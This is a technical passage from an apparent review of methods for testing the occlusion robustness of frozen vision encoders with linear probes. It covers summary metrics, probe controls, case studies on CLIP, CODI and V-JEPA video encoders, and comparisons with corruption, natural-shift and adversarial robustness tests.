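A mixed-level probe can show why a transfer gap exists. In the car and ship example, the boundary z₂ = 2z₁ classifies both intact and half-covered images correctly. The clean probe learned z₁ = z₂ only because nothing in its training data favoured the other boundary. Here the mixed-level probe matches the accuracy of the matched probes at every occlusion level, and adding some occluded images to the classifier's training data is enough to close the gap. If the mixed-level probe is clearly less accurate than the matched probes,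 the best boundary changes with the occlusion level.

In pilot tests, a probe trained on the features of complete images fell almost to chance accuracy on the completed features, although matched probes were very accurate on the same features. This extreme transfer gap arises because a large part of the average comes from the predictor, whose outputs differ from the encoder's. The outputs of another JEPA model, V-JEPA 2, were so far from the true features that they would have seemed useless by a distance measure, yet a matched probe on them was accurate. These results are for completed features, so they don't measure the transfer gap for the encoders alone.

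The shape of the mask also matters. At 56% occlusion, a matched probe on I-JEPA alone reached 89.6% accuracy on ImageNet-9 when the central rectangle was masked and 98.2% when the same number of patches was masked at random. The scattered patches used by Deperrois and colleagues may therefore cause much less readout loss than a single block of the same area.

### Measuring the representations directly

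Besides accuracy, Tsybina, Tyukin and colleagues (2026), in *The Neuromorphic Supremacy*, measured how classes of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST) move and spread as the images deteriorate. They use three quantities:

- **Cluster size** is the average distance between the representation of an image and the mean of its class.
- **Inter-cluster distance** is the distance between the means of two classes.
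- **Cluster shift** is the distance between a class's mean on intact images and its mean on corrupted ones.

They average each quantity over the classes or pairs of classes and divide by the square root of the representations' total variance, so that scale doesn't matter.

Larger clusters and smaller distances between them make classes overlap more, which should appear as readout loss. If the clusters shift but keep their size and spacing, a matched probe's boundary can be fitted to their new positions while a clean probe's boundary stays fixed, which produces a transfer gap. Cluster shift differs from the distance ratio of Deperrois and colleagues, which averages the movements of individual images. If occlusion moves the images of a class in random directions, that ratio rises and the cluster grows, but the class mean may hardly move.

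Cluster size and inter-cluster distance are not independent measurements. The total variance is the sum of the variance within classes and the variance between them, so after the division one can grow only at the expense of the other. For K equally common classes, a normalised cluster size S and average distance D must satisfy

D ≤ √( (2K/(K − 1)) (1 − S²) )

Tsybina and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on clean digits and then flipped 30% of the pixels in the test images. Its accuracy fell from over 96% to about 43%, and the cluster size was 0.84. At that size, the formula limits the average distance between classes to about 0.81, and the measured value was 0.73. The smallest distance between any two classes was only 0.35. This is more informative than the average, which can be high even when two classes have merged.

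To test occlusion, Tsybina and colleagues placed a second digit in a corner of the image. When this digit was half the size of the target image, the transformer reached 68% accuracy, with a cluster size of 0.67 and a smallest distance of 0.61. A version with a preliminary stage that imitates neurons and astrocytes, the cells that support them, reached 87%, with values of 0.62 and 0.91. The clusters are almost equally compact, so the gain seems to come from better separation of the closest classes. But the second system was tested on only five of the ten digits. Guessing is right twice as often with five classes, and fewer pairs of classes can lie close together, so part of the advantage comes from the easier test. A version that handled all ten digits reached 74%. The transformer and its competitors were trained as complete classifiers, but the three measurements work the same way on a frozen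 encoder.

Cluster shift, like the distance ratio, ignores direction. To connect it with a clean probe, a researcher can calculate how much it changes the lead of the correct class t over a rival k:

change in lead = (w_t − w_k) · (μ_t(p) − μ_t(0))

Here w_t and w_k are the rows of W for the two classes, and μ_t(p) is the mean representation of class t at occlusion level p. If the cars in the example behave like the one described, half-covering them changes their average lead over ships by −5, from 4 to −1. This calculation requires no new probe and shows which class the occluded images are moving towards.

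### Controls for the probe

Both parts of the fall depend on the probe as well as the encoder, and a few inexpensive controls help to separate them.

Alain and Bengio found that networks with random weights already support fairly good probes, so running the same test on an untrained copy of the encoder shows how much of the matched accuracy comes from training. The untrained copy's transfer gap may be small simply because its accuracy has little room to fall, for example if a probe scores 30% on intact images and chance is 10%. It is therefore better to compare the accuracies themselves than the gaps.

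**Raw pixels.** A linear probe can also use the image itself in place of z. With a fill value of 0, this baseline has a simple mathematical form. Let c_j be the amount that patch j adds to the lead of the correct class over a rival. If the program covers each patch with probability p, the lead has

mean = (1 − p) Σ_j c_j  and  standard deviation = √( p(1 − p) Σ_j c_j² )

Occlusion shrinks the average lead but never reverses it, so it causes errors only when chance hides too many of the patches that support the label. Suppose 40 patches each add 1 and 24 each subtract 1, for a lead of 16. At p = 0.5, the lead averages 8 with a standard deviation of 4, and the label flips in only about 2% of cases. At p = 0.9, the lead averages 1.6 with a standard deviation of 2.4, and the label flips in about a quarter of cases. A pixel probe can therefore have a fairly flat curve even if it is inaccurate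 on intact images. An encoder's flat curve is impressive only if it lies well above the pixel probe's.

The random-label control of Hewitt and Liang (2019) works for language because words recur in the test set and keep their random labels there. Photographs don't recur, so any probe scores at chance on new images with random labels. One can instead give every training photograph a random label, train the probe on the intact versions and test it on covered versions of the same photographs. A high score would mean that the probe can recognise individual pictures from fragments. This is a real danger in small datasets such as Gijzen's, which has 205 training images with 768 features each. With more features than images, a linear probe can usually fit any labels.

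Many probes are trained with a regularisation penalty, λ‖W‖², which discourages large weights. If the penalty is too weak, a matched probe may overfit its training images and do badly on new ones. M(p) is then too low, which makes the readout loss look larger and the transfer gap smaller than they are. Without any penalty, a probe that separates its training images perfectly can keep lowering its loss by increasing its weights, so the result also depends on when training stops. A fair comparison uses the same number of training images for each probe and chooses λ separately for each, using validation images at the occlusion level the probe was trained on. Choosing the clean probe's λ on occluded images would tune it to occlusion, when it is meant to be fitted only to clean images.

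### Choice of layer

Most probes use the encoder's last layer, where classes of intact images are usually easiest to separate. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that earlier layers often work better when the test data differ from the training data. They froze published image classifiers and fitted linear probes to each layer, using either ordinary training data (as for a clean probe) or data with the same shift as the test set (as for a matched probe).

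With plenty of shifted training data, the best intermediate layer of the ResNets (a family of convolutional networks) beat the last layer by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10 images with noise and other corruptions. The gain was 1.6 points on a similar set with 100 classes, and 16.8 points on coloured digits whose colours no longer matched their labels in the usual way. Vision transformers gained little, between −0.2 and 1.3 points on the same three datasets. With only ordinary training data, earlier layers gave gains of 7% on the coloured digits and 20% on a set of face photographs. Results were similar with non-linear probes, and when the comparison controlled for the number of features in each layer.

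None of these tests used occlusion. The networks were also trained with labels, which can lead the last layer to discard information the labels don't require, so encoders trained without labels may behave differently. Uselis and Oh also used shifted validation images to help choose the best layer, even for probes trained on ordinary data. Doing the same in an occlusion test would mean using covered images to help choose the layer, so the probe would no longer be strictly clean.

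Kang, Midler and colleagues compared networks trained on images of intact clothing with networks trained on images of occluded clothing. They used linear regression to predict the activity in one network from the activity in the same layer of the other. The two kinds of network were almost as similar on intact images as two networks with the same training, but they differed clearly on occluded images, especially in higher layers. The researchers suggest that adapting only the top layers may be enough to handle occlusion, which would favour fitting a new probe over retraining the encoder.

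Calculating M(p) and C(p) for every layer also helps separate the sources of readout loss. All layers process the same occluded image, so the same evidence is missing for each. If matched accuracy at 50% occlusion is 70% in one layer and 60% in a later one, the ten-point drop occurred inside the encoder.

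## Summarising the curve, and what it shows for current vision models

Testing several encoders, layers and occluders produces more curves than a reader can compare by eye, so most papers reduce each curve to a single number. Which encoder ranks first can depend on which number is used.

### Ways of summarising a curve

The simplest summary is the clean probe's accuracy C(p) at one occlusion level, such as 50%. Many papers instead give the share of the accuracy on intact images, A₀, that the probe loses at that level:

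relative drop = (A₀ − C(p)) / A₀

The remaining share, C(p)/A₀, is often called retention. Both depend on a single level, while the area under the curve uses all of them. For m + 1 equally spaced levels from p₀ = 0 to p_m = 1,

area = (1/m) Σ_{i=1..m} [C(p_{i−1}) + C(p_i)] / 2

This is the accuracy to expect if every occlusion level from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Dividing it by the accuracy on intact images gives

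normalised area = area / A₀

Suppose clean probes on two encoders have these accuracies on a balanced test set with ten classes:

| Share covered | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Encoder B | 60% | 56% | 48% | 30% | 10% |

The summaries disagree about which encoder is better:

| Summary | Encoder A | Encoder B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
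| Accuracy at 50% | 50% | 48% | A |
| Accuracy at 75% | 25% | 30% | B |
| Relative drop at 50% | 44% | 20% | B |
| Area | 50.0% | 42.3% | A |
| Normalised area | 55.6% | 70.4% | B |

Encoder A is usually the better choice for practical use because it is more accurate up to half coverage and on average over all levels. Encoder B keeps a larger share of its accuracy, mainly because its accuracy starts lower. Subtracting chance accuracy first, as with the floor, gives normalised areas of 50% for A and 64.5% for B, so B still ranks higher on this measure.

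Dividing by A₀ can penalise an improvement. If encoder A's accuracy on intact images rises from 90% to 95% and the rest of its curve stays the same, its area grows slightly, but its normalised area falls from 55.6% to 53.3%. A probe that always guesses has a relative drop of zero and a normalised area of 100%. *PoseBench* (2026), which tests how well encoders retrieve images of objects in a matching pose, reports a similar case. The score of DeiT III, a transformer trained with labels, barely fell as less of the object's surface was visible, but it was only 0.53 to 0.57 at every visibility level, compared with an average of 0.74 for DINOv2. *PoseBench* attributes the flat curve to a floor effect.

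The area also depends on the range of occlusion levels tested. If the test stops at 75% coverage, encoder A's normalised area rises from 55.6% to 67.6%, because the average no longer includes the hardest images. Areas from different papers are comparable only if the levels, the occluder and the test set match. Reporting A₀ with any normalised score lets readers recover the original value.

### CLIP on partly hidden military vehicles

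The choice of summary makes a large difference in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025). The study tested several versions of CLIP on photographs of 18 types of vehicle, such as the T-72 tank and the Boxer troop carrier. Each type had about 50 images, of which 16 were for training and 4 for validation, leaving roughly 540 images in total for testing.

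They covered an exact share of each image in grey, from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, with five occluders:

- **Snow** consists of dots 1 to 3 pixels wide.
- **Rain** consists of thin, nearly vertical streaks.
- **Slide** covers the image from left to right, as if the vehicle were passing behind a wall.
- **Bars** are six evenly spaced vertical bars that grow wider.
- **Grid** removes random cells of a 10 × 10 grid.

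The results tables group snow and rain as scattered occluders and the other three types, including grid cells, as contiguous. However, grid cells are also scattered, and the paper's description of its methods groups them with snow and rain.

One experiment compared three ways of using the same pretrained network, a version of CLIP called CLIPA. Zero-shot classification involves no training on vehicle photographs. The network turns the name of each vehicle type into a vector, and the image gets the label whose vector is most similar to its own. The linear probe was trained on the 16 images per class with the encoder frozen, while full fine-tuning also updated the encoder. The training images were altered in colour, geometry and size but not deliberately occluded, so the probe is close to one trained on clean images.

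The table gives the published normalised areas, with the ordinary areas obtained by multiplying them by the accuracy on intact images.

| Method | Intact images | Snow, normalised | Snow, area | Average of five, normalised | Average of five, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% | 65.1% | 36.2% |
| Linear probe | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% | 57.7% | 48.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% | 62.9% | 58.7% |

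By normalised area, the linear probe is far less robust to snow than zero-shot classification. By ordinary area the two are tied, and over all five occluders the probe leads by 12 points. Van Woerden and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's low score comes partly from dividing by a higher accuracy. (The paper's abstract gives that accuracy as 88.0%, but the results table and the text around it give 84.0%.)

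The curves also cross, which division does not explain. With 30% of the image covered in snow, the probe is 43.1% accurate and zero-shot classification is 49.1% accurate. Each accuracy comes from one test run on about 540 images and has a standard error of about two points, so the six-point difference is probably real but not precisely measured.

The probe does worse than zero-shot classification on the snowy images, although both use the same frozen encoder. Van Woerden and colleagues suggest that the encoder's last layers may have discarded spatial details that a linear probe would need, but this can't explain the difference. Zero-shot classification is also linear, since each class score is a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights taken from the class name's vector. So there is a linear boundary that gets 49.1% on the snowy images, and the probe's boundary is worse. At least six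 points of the probe's fall therefore belong to the transfer gap in the earlier decomposition. The small training set is a likely cause. With 288 images and typically 768 or more entries in z, many boundaries separate the training images perfectly, and nothing in the training favours one that also works in snow.

The problem of division does not affect a comparison between a convolutional version of CLIP and a transformer, ViT-B/16, because both had a zero-shot accuracy of 34.8% on intact images. The transformer's normalised area was much larger for snow (60.0% against 38.2%) and rain (54.7% against 32.6%), which are fine, scattered occluders, but only slightly larger for the slide (74.8% against 72.2%), which is a single large one.

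Scattered occluders also reduced accuracy more within each network. In a larger CLIP model, PE-Core-ViT-L, accuracy fell by 21.6 points when bars covered 80% of the image and by 60.2 points when rain did. This seems to contradict Nguyen and Nguyen, who found that scattered patches did less harm than a central rectangle. The size of the pieces probably explains the difference. Their scattered masks hid whole transformer patches and left the others intact, whereas dots a few pixels wide damage nearly every patch.

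### A nearest-neighbour test of CODI

Several studies from 2026 test newer encoders under occlusion, but few use a clean linear probe. *CODI* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the representations of the labelled training images. It predicts a test image's label by a vote among the stored representations most similar to the test image's, with closer ones counting for more. In the standard setting, all stored representations come from intact images, so the readout is clean, though it fits no weights.

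CODI is a way of training vision transformers without labels. It builds on the method behind DINOv2, in which a student network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing teacher network. Part of the student's image is masked, and for each masked patch the student predicts the teacher's output at that position. Dai and colleagues found that the class token, which summarises the whole image, draws mostly on a few distinctive patches, such as an animal's eyes. They therefore mix some of the teacher's output for the whole image into the target for each masked patch:

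new target = 0.9 × (output for the patch) + 0.1 × (output for the whole image)

The occlusion test masked a random 0 to 90% of the patches in ImageNet photographs. CODI was more accurate at every level than a DINOv2 retrained on the same data with the same settings, and its lead grew with the share masked. On intact images, the two methods differed by only 0.2 to 0.8 points, depending on network size, so a growing lead would appear in any of the summaries.

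Dai and colleagues conclude that CODI relies less on a few distinctive patches. Results from random masking support this only indirectly, because random masking hides distinctive and ordinary patches equally often. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) used a more direct test on an MAE, masking the patches that receive the most attention. The model's accuracy on selected ImageNet classes remained high with half of the most attended patches masked, and was still 60.8% with 90% masked. But the encoder had been fine-tuned with labels, so the result does not describe a frozen encoder with a clean probe.

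A nearest-neighbour curve can also differ from a linear probe's curve for the same encoder, because a linear probe can give no weight to directions that carry no information about the class, while nearest-neighbour similarity depends on all directions. In the car and ship example, the shift from (3, 1) to (6, 4) left both class scores unchanged because it ran parallel to the boundary. But it changed the direction of z, which may change which stored images are most similar.

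### Four video encoders with an attentive probe

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared four frozen video encoders, each with about 300 million parameters. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 were trained to predict the representations of hidden parts of a video, while VideoMAEv2 was trained to reconstruct the pixels of the hidden parts. VideoPrism was trained to match videos with text and also used a form of masked prediction.

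The readout was an attentive probe, a small transformer that learns which tokens to use when classifying the video. It has about 15.9 million parameters and isn't linear, so it can use information that a linear probe on the average token would miss. Its training protocol includes no occluded videos, so it appears to be a clean readout.

The main test used 1,720 short videos of hand movements in 174 classes, such as pushing something from left to right. Alrasheed and colleagues occluded them in three ways, at three levels each:

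- A grey square moved across the frame. Its side was 10, 30 or 50% of the frame's shorter side, so in a square frame it never hid more than a quarter of the area at once.
- Some of the frames (12.5, 37.5 or 62.5%) froze, repeating the last visible frame.
- Patch dropout set 10, 30 or 50% of the video to zero, in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and two frames.

V-JEPA 2.1 was the most accurate in all nine conditions. With half of the blocks set to zero, it reached 46.1% and VideoPrism reached 2.7%, compared with 63.6% and 20.6% on an almost identical selection of intact videos. How their losses compare again depends on the summary. Both lost about 18 percentage points, but that was 28% of V-JEPA 2.1's accuracy on intact videos and 87% of VideoPrism's. Here the encoder that was better on intact videos also has the smaller relative drop, so its lead does not come from dividing by A₀.

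Alrasheed and colleagues repeated the tests on kitchen videos in 106 classes and included the older V-JEPA 1. The table gives accuracy on intact videos and average retention over three levels.

| Encoder | Intact videos | Moving square | Frozen frames | Patch dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
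| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| VideoPrism | 34.1% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

Since VideoMAEv2 was also trained on masked videos, Alrasheed and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's lead mainly to predicting representations instead of pixels. The table gives only limited support for this. V-JEPA 1 also predicts representations, but under patch dropout it retains hardly more than VideoMAEv2. Most of V-JEPA 2.1's lead in retention therefore comes from changes made after V-JEPA 1, and the versions also differ in training data, video length and resolution. In their limitations section, Alrasheed and colleagues are more cautious, calling the results consistent with an effect of the training objective rather than proof of one.

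The study also measured the cosine similarity between representations of occluded and intact videos. With half of the blocks missing, VideoPrism's similarity stayed above 0.98, but its accuracy fell to 2.7%. Alrasheed and colleagues conclude that stable features are not necessarily usable. When they replaced the video with pure noise, VideoPrism's similarity still stayed above 0.77, so its vectors seem to point in much the same direction whatever the input. A similarity of 0.98 could therefore still be a large change compared with the differences between classes, which may explain the loss of accuracy. The ratio R of Deperrois and colleagues allows for this by dividing the movement under occlusion by the distance between classes.

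V-JEPA 2.1 also did best in a test without a probe. In a simulated robot task, a planner used each frozen encoder under noise, snow and patch dropout. The planner completed 83 of 180 attempts with V-JEPA 2.1, 12 with VideoPrism and 1 with VideoMAEv2.

### Blockwise training and a single visible patch

Römer and Dickscheid (2026), in *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers*, used a linear probe, but apparently a matched one. They divided a 12-layer video transformer into four or six blocks and trained each block to reconstruct masked video, without passing error signals between blocks. For comparison, they trained the same network end to end, as is usual.

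Their occlusion test used synthetic videos of moving stripes, and the probe had to identify properties of the stripes, such as their orientation and contrast. They set everything except one patch to zero. With frames of 128 × 128 pixels and patches of 16 × 16, this covers 63 of 64 positions, or 98%. So small a fragment of a photograph would rarely identify the object, but one patch of a striped pattern still contains most of the information the probe needs. A loss of accuracy therefore reflects the encoder's limitations more than missing information.

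Römer and Dickscheid report that, from the second block on, the relative drop was larger for the blockwise networks than for those trained end to end. The blockwise networks were slightly less accurate on the full videos, and dividing by a lower accuracy makes the relative drop larger, so the division may have contributed to this result. They suggest that single patches have less influence in blockwise networks. The difference was less consistent when the videos contained two striped patterns and two visible patches. They left out real videos of human actions because the accuracy of all the networks became too low and variable to compare.

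They say they repeated the probing on the occluded videos, which suggests that they fitted new probes to those videos. If so, the drop in accuracy measures readout loss without any transfer gap, so it can't be compared directly with the drop for a probe trained on clean videos. The study also used only one occlusion level, so it can't show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly.

### What masked pretraining teaches an encoder

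CODI, DINOv2, MAE and all four video encoders were trained on inputs with missing parts. Occluded images are therefore new to a probe trained on clean images, but they partly resemble the encoder's training inputs. A good result may reflect the encoder's training on missing patches, an objection Richards also raised to the dreaming model.

The masking used in pretraining can closely resemble the occlusion used in the test. Dai and colleagues mask between 10 and 50% of the patches in half of the large crops during pretraining, then mask random patches again in the test. Only the test levels above 50% exceed the pretraining range. CODI and the retrained DINOv2 are exposed to the same masks, so the comparison between them is fair. It shows which method learns more from masked images, but it doesn't show which would handle an unfamiliar occluder better.

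Kong and Zhang (2022), in *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, argue that masked pretraining teaches encoders to produce similar features whichever patches are missing. They start from the loss of an MAE, in which an encoder f processes the visible patches v and a decoder d reconstructs the hidden patches h:

L = ‖d(f(v)) − h‖²

If the encoder loses no information, some decoder d′ can also reconstruct the hidden patches from their own representation, so that h ≈ d′(f(h)). Substituting this gives

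L ≈ ‖d(f(v)) − d′(f(h))‖²

The loss now compares two representations of the same image, each computed from the part the other lacks. Training reduces the difference between them, as methods like SimCLR do for two altered versions of a photograph. Kong and Zhang trained a network directly on a relaxed version of this second form, and it reached 82.7% accuracy after fine-tuning, close to the 83.1% of an ordinary MAE trained for as long.

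The argument has a gap, because the loss compares the outputs of the decoders rather than the representations themselves. The encoder could still record in z which patches were missing, as long as the decoders ignored it. Kong and Zhang therefore measured the similarity directly, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For n images, let X hold the representations of the full versions and Y those of the masked versions, one row per image, after subtracting the mean of each column. Then

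CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if both sets of vectors have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and scale. With 10 to 90% of the patches dropped, CKA stayed high for MAE in every block of the network. It was lower for a network trained with labels and for MoCo v3, which learns from altered versions of photographs without masks, especially when many patches were missing.

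This invariance does not require knowledge of objects. Kong and Zhang found it even after pretraining an MAE on a single image, which can't have taught the encoder much about the classes of ImageNet. Like the dreaming model without its REM phase, such an encoder can be stable under occlusion but of little use for telling classes apart. It lost much of this stability after fine-tuning with labels, and its CKA fell below 0.5 with 70% of the patches missing. An MAE pretrained on all of ImageNet was less sensitive to heavy masking after fine-tuning.

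High CKA does not guarantee a flat curve for a clean probe. CKA subtracts the means of X and Y separately, so it stays at 1 if masking moves all representations by the same amount in the same direction. This shift can still produce a large transfer gap, as can the cluster shift that Tsybina and colleagues measure.

### Testing with an unfamiliar occluder

One way to test how far this invariance extends is to use a type of cover that the encoder never trained on. Cadet, Aloufi and colleagues (2023) did something close to this in *Evaluating The Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Background/Foreground Removal*. They hid either the centre or the border of each image with a circular mask, or removed the object or its background along the object's outline. MAEs don't train with either type of cover.

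They fitted linear classifiers to the frozen representations of each version of the images, apparently training and testing on the same version, which would make these matched probes. The table gives balanced accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and the relative drop when only the centre of the image is visible.

| Encoder | Intact | Centre visible | Relative drop | Border visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
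| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 59% | 52% | 12% | 33% |
| DINOv2 | 86% | 77% | 10% | 44% |
| MAE | 46% | 32% | 30% | 22% |

Cadet and colleagues expected MAE to be more robust because of its training, but on this dataset its relative drop was the largest for both masks. On Caltech-101, a dataset of larger photographs, MAE lost no accuracy when only the centre was visible, but fell from 69% to 25% when only the border was. Nguyen and Nguyen also found large losses for MAE with a central rectangular mask, so training on images with missing patches does not make it robust to every mask.

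In MAE's representation space, more than 80% of an image's nearest neighbours came from the same version of the dataset, such as other images with only the centre visible. Masked and intact images therefore formed separate groups, so a clean probe on MAE could also have a large transfer gap.

These encoders differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of masked pretraining. A controlled version would train the same network several times, changing only the masks. Suppose one copy trains without masks, one with square masks and one with diagonal stripes, and clean probes on all three have the same accuracy on intact images. The invented accuracies below are for half-covered images:

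| Masks in pretraining | Tested with squares | Tested with stripes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 44% |
| Squares | 62% | 50% |
| Stripes | 51% | 60% |

Training with squares adds 17 points on squares but only 6 on stripes. Training with stripes adds 16 points on stripes and 6 on squares. In both cases, the encoder gains six points on a type of mask it was not trained on, and the rest of the gain depends on training with the particular mask. If the researcher had tested only the mask used in training, the whole gain would have looked like better generalisation.

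Few research groups can afford to retrain a large encoder three times. With a published encoder, they can instead choose an occluder that differs from its training masks in shape, size and fill, and plot the curve next to one for a mask like those used in training, with the same share of the image covered. If only the curve for the training-style mask is flat, training on such masks is the more likely explanation. Random crops also matter when choosing the occluder, because cropping, as Kong and Zhang point out, is a kind of masking that removes everything outside a rectangle. Many encoders train on random crops, so a cover that advances from one edge of the image, like the slide in the vehicle study, may resemble the training images even for an encoder that never trained with masks.

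## How the test compares with other measures of robustness

Occlusion tests only hide parts of an image, even when the occluder is unfamiliar. Other robustness tests blur the image, replace photographs with drawings or change pixels to cause errors, and some train a new probe before testing. The conclusions a score can support depend on how the images change and what is retrained.

| Test | What changes | What trains on the changed images | What a high score supports |
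|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a clean probe | The visible share of the image | Nothing | The existing readout works on partial images |
| Common corruptions | Noise, blur, weather, compression | Nothing | The existing readout works on degraded images |
| Natural shifts | The source or style of the images | Nothing | The existing readout works on images from elsewhere |
| Adversarial perturbations | Small pixel changes chosen to cause errors | Nothing | The readout withstands the attacks tried |
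| New dataset | Images and classes | A new probe | The features are reusable |

### Common image corruptions

For several years after its release in 2019, ImageNet-C was the standard robustness test for image classifiers. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five strengths. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. None of them covers part of the image with a patch. The test requires no retraining, so it can also be used on a frozen encoder with a probe trained on clean images.

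The usual score compares a network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE_c = 100 × (network's error rate on corruption c) / (AlexNet's error rate on corruption c)

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, recommend this score for comparing networks with different error rates on clean images, but it only partly corrects for that difference. Suppose AlexNet mislabels 80% of the images with some corruption, while one network's error rate rises from 20% to 40% and another's from 30% to 50%. Both rates rise by 20 points, but the networks' scores, as percentages of AlexNet's error rate, are 50 and 62.5, so the network that was better on clean images also looks more robust. The normalised area has the opposite bias, since dividing by A₀ can penalise a more accurate encoder.

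Li and colleagues built LAION-C because blur and noise are no longer new to encoders trained on web images. It has 273 images in each of 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair. Each distortion has five strengths, from nearly harmless to so severe that people or a standard vision transformer can only guess. Across nine models trained on the same web collection, accuracy has a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on LAION-C and about 10 on older test sets, so LAION-C separates the models much better.

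To check that the distorted images still contained enough information, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large transformer, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 training images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 42.8 |
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% | 35.4 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 42.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 25.4 |
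| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% | 27.0 |
| Brightness checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 9.6 |
| None (intact images) | 99.8% | 99.2% | −0.6 |

Comparing the original network with one trained on the distortion is a whole-network version of comparing a clean probe with a matched one. With stickers, training on the distortion recovers 42.8 of the 75.2 points of accuracy lost. The original network's accuracies on stickers and geometric shapes differ by 40 points, although both occlude the object.

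Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, and the best model was far more accurate than the best person on both of these distortions. The researchers suspect that models use background pixels as well as the object. The same could happen in an occlusion test, where a probe may still predict "ship" if scattered patches hide most of the ship but leave some sea visible.

### Natural shifts and effective robustness

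In a natural shift, the test images are unmodified, but they come from a different source than the training images. Four test sets for ImageNet classifiers are common, and *U-JEPA* (2026), which uses them to test an encoder trained on images and text, lists their sizes:

| Test set | Images | Classes | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs, collected like the original test set |
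| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,000 | Sketches |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |

A clean probe can be run on these tests without any change. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trains linear classifiers on features of ordinary ImageNet images and tests them on all four sets. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does much the same with a range of frozen encoders, including DINOv3, and follows the clean-probe rule of never using the shifted sets to choose settings.

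Accuracy on a shifted set depends strongly on accuracy on the original one. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points instead of 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define effective robustness:

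ρ = (accuracy on shifted images) − β(accuracy on standard images)

The function β predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimate it from 78 classifiers trained on ImageNet without special methods for robustness. They convert each accuracy a to log(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, and fit a straight line. If β were 68% for the first model and 79% for the second, their effective robustness would be +7 and −3 points.

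On ImageNet-V2, standard accuracy accounts for almost all of the variation in shifted accuracy among these classifiers (r² = 1.00 after rounding). Most methods designed to improve robustness did not lift models above the fitted line. The main exception was training on more varied data, but the gains on the new test sets were small (2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 classes) and did not always appear. One network trained on 300 million images fell 0.23 points below the line.

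A method can raise ρ while lowering both standard and shifted accuracy, so a model with a positive ρ is not necessarily useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes. In a test that scores each model on its worst frame from a short stretch of video, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

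The same approach would help with the A₀ problem in occlusion curves. A researcher could measure clean-probe accuracy on intact and half-covered images for several dozen encoders, fit β, and report how far each encoder lies above or below the line. The fit would apply only to that occluder and occlusion level, and it would depend on which encoders the researcher counts as ordinary.

The two tests would still differ in how much accuracy an ideal classifier loses. It should lose almost none on the natural shifts that Taori and colleagues chose, because people had checked the images, but some loss is unavoidable as more of the input is occluded.

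### Adversarial perturbations

Attackers usually keep adversarial perturbations too small for people to notice, typically by changing no pixel by more than a small amount ε. Occlusion completely changes the pixels in certain patches, usually placed at random, and leaves the rest alone. The adversarial test therefore measures the worst case within a narrow limit, while the occlusion curve measures an average over much larger changes.

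A probe can be accurate on average under random masks and still fail often when an attacker chooses the mask. Suppose a probe labels an image correctly under 90% of random masks. If its errors on different masks were independent, it would label the image correctly under all of ten random masks only about 35% of the time. An attacker who could choose among those ten masks would therefore succeed about 65% of the time.

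Most adversarial tests need labels, because an attack succeeds when the predicted class changes. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, propose measures for the encoder alone. One is the breakaway risk, the probability that an attack moves an image's representation closer to another image than to its own original:

P( d(E(x̂), E(x′)) < d(E(x̂), E(x)) )

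Here d is a distance between representations, x and x′ are two randomly drawn images, and x̂ is the permitted alteration of x that moves its representation furthest. In another attack, called impersonation, an attacker alters a picture of a cat until its representation resembles that of a dog. With access only to the encoder, the attacker can fool a classifier built on top of it. Adversarial training of MoCo v2, an encoder trained without labels, halved the success rate of impersonation against a linear probe.

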